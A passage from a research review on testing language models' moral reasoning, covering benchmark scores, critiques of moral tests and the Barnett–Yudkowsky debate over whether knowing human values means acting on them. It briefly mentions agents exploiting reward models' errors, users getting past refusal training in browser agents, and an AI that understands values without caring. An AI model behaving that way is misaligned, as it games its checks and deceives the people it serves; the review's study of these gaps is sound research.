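| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 53% | 41% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | No clear difference | 45% |
| Llama 3.3 | No clear difference | No clear difference |

No model did significantly worse than people on any task with the published dilemmas. With the new cases, three models were worse than people at finding the relevant features, and two of those were also worse at weighing them. The models did about as well as people at giving reasons and reaching conclusions, and Gemini 1.5 Flash was better than people at identifying missing information.

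Kilov and colleagues conclude that standard dilemmas make models look more competent than they are. The result supports this, but the experiments differed in several ways. The new cases could not have been in the models' training data, so the models couldn't rely on memory. The new cases also included irrelevant details and lacked the loaded words. Any of these differences may have made the models do worse. Adding irrelevant details to only some of the new cases would have shown how much the details mattered.

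The comparison also favoured people, because the researchers chose the best of several human responses for each case but used each model's first one. The scores depend on what the raters liked, which may include style. The philosophers' responses scored no higher than those of ordinary people, so either training in moral philosophy doesn't help with these tasks or the raters didn't notice when it did. All six models are also much weaker than today's best models.

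RIET Lab tested twelve frontier models on applying a moral principle to a situation, and they did poorly. Follow-up experiments suggested that the required output format and the way the task was framed caused much of the poor performance, which is another reason to be cautious about low scores.

### What most moral tests measure

*Beyond Verdicts*, by Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that tested language models' moral competence. All but one tested whether models could reach a verdict, and 52 compared the models' judgments with a reference answer. Only 27 assessed the quality of the reasoning. None checked whether a model's stated justification was the basis for its verdict.

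Almost all the papers used cases with the relevant features already picked out. Snoswell and colleagues compare this to doing 99% of the work for the model and testing it on the last 1%. They found one possible exception, a 2021 study in which models had to act within a stream of events. Only three papers tested whether a model could tell that it needed more information.

They also object to scoring models against a single right answer, because reasonable people disagree about many moral questions. They would rather test whether a model's verdicts fall within a reasonable range, whether it can justify them, whether it treats similar cases alike, and whether its mistakes are reasonable. This objection applies less to tests of value understanding as defined here. People may disagree about whether a lie was wrong, but there can still be a right answer about what a particular person thinks of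 it, and researchers can ask that person.

### Knowing what people value and acting on it

In a 2023 post, *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, the AI researcher Matthew Barnett argued that GPT-4's answers showed that part of the problem of aligning AI was easier than researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) had expected. On his reading, they had thought it would be very hard to give a machine a way to tell good outcomes from bad ones. MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky had illustrated the problem with a machine that grants wishes. Someone asks it to get their mother out of a burning building, and it blows up the building, which throws her out.

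GPT-4 can explain what is wrong with that plan, and Barnett thought it judged ordinary outcomes about as well as most people do. He claimed that developers now had something they could consult about which outcomes people value. He didn't claim that GPT-4 would act on those judgments or that the alignment problem was solved.

Yudkowsky replied that the hard part was always supposed to be getting an AI to pursue what people value, not getting it to predict their judgments. A sufficiently capable AI will learn what people approve of whatever its goals are, because that is a fact about the world. A con artist, for example, has to know what the victim cares about. Rob Bensinger had made the same point ten years earlier in the post *The genie knows, but doesn't care*.

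Some of this dispute is about what people at MIRI meant in their older writings, which no experiment can settle. The practical disagreement is about how much it helps to have a machine that judges outcomes well. In Barnett's favor, developers can use its judgments to train or check other systems, which they couldn't do with knowledge hidden inside an uncooperative AI. But a machine that judges ordinary outcomes reliably may fail when another system searches for whatever it rates highly, as accurate reward models have done.

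Progress since 2023 mostly supports Barnett's claim about judgment. Seth Lazar, a philosopher who worked on both *Discerning What Matters* and *Beyond Verdicts*, thought before 2022 that building moral competence into machines was close to hopeless, but in *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* he describes AI systems as "probably more adept at moral reasoning than the median human". May does not think current systems have moral competence, though he thinks future ones might. They disagree partly about whether good answers are enough, since May wants evidence that a model responds to the relevant reasons.

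Some evidence also suggests that a model's moral judgments can improve another system's behaviour. In the 2021 study that Snoswell and colleagues singled out, researchers used a model of everyday morality to steer an agent's choices. According to MINT Lab, the agent behaved immorally 39% less often and did its tasks just as well. This use is close to the one Barnett had in mind, but the result doesn't show that the method would work with a far more capable agent that could find the moral model's mistakes.

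MIRI's distinction has also held up. Snoswell and colleagues say that language models' moral understanding far exceeds their moral behaviour, and that understanding doesn't predict behaviour. One 2024 study they cite tested models trained to refuse harmful requests and found that users could easily get around this training when the models worked as agents in a web browser. This is evidence that a model's good behaviour in conversation may not carry over to its actions, although it doesn't show what the model would do when nobody is trying to manipulate it.

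Lazar similarly distinguishes recognising reasons from being disposed to act on them. He points out that either can occur without the other, since some people reliably do the right thing but are bad at explaining why. He hopes that improving models' moral reasoning will also improve their conduct, but he calls this a bet and concedes that a doctorate in moral philosophy isn't the most direct way to become a better person. He suspects that moral reasoning is part of why Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, has been so successful, but this is only a conjecture because the agent's developers changed many other things at the same time.

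Snoswell and colleagues see the gap between understanding and behaviour as an opportunity. Checking an answer is often easier than producing one, so a model that judges moral reasoning well could help train another to act well. Reward models already work this way, so the approach shares their weakness under heavy optimisation.

A reward model only scores responses, so testing it can show what it has learned about people's values but not whether an agent would act on them. Researchers have to test the policy to find that out. They could ask it what the people in some situation would want, then put it in that situation with a task that would be easier to complete by ignoring what those people want.
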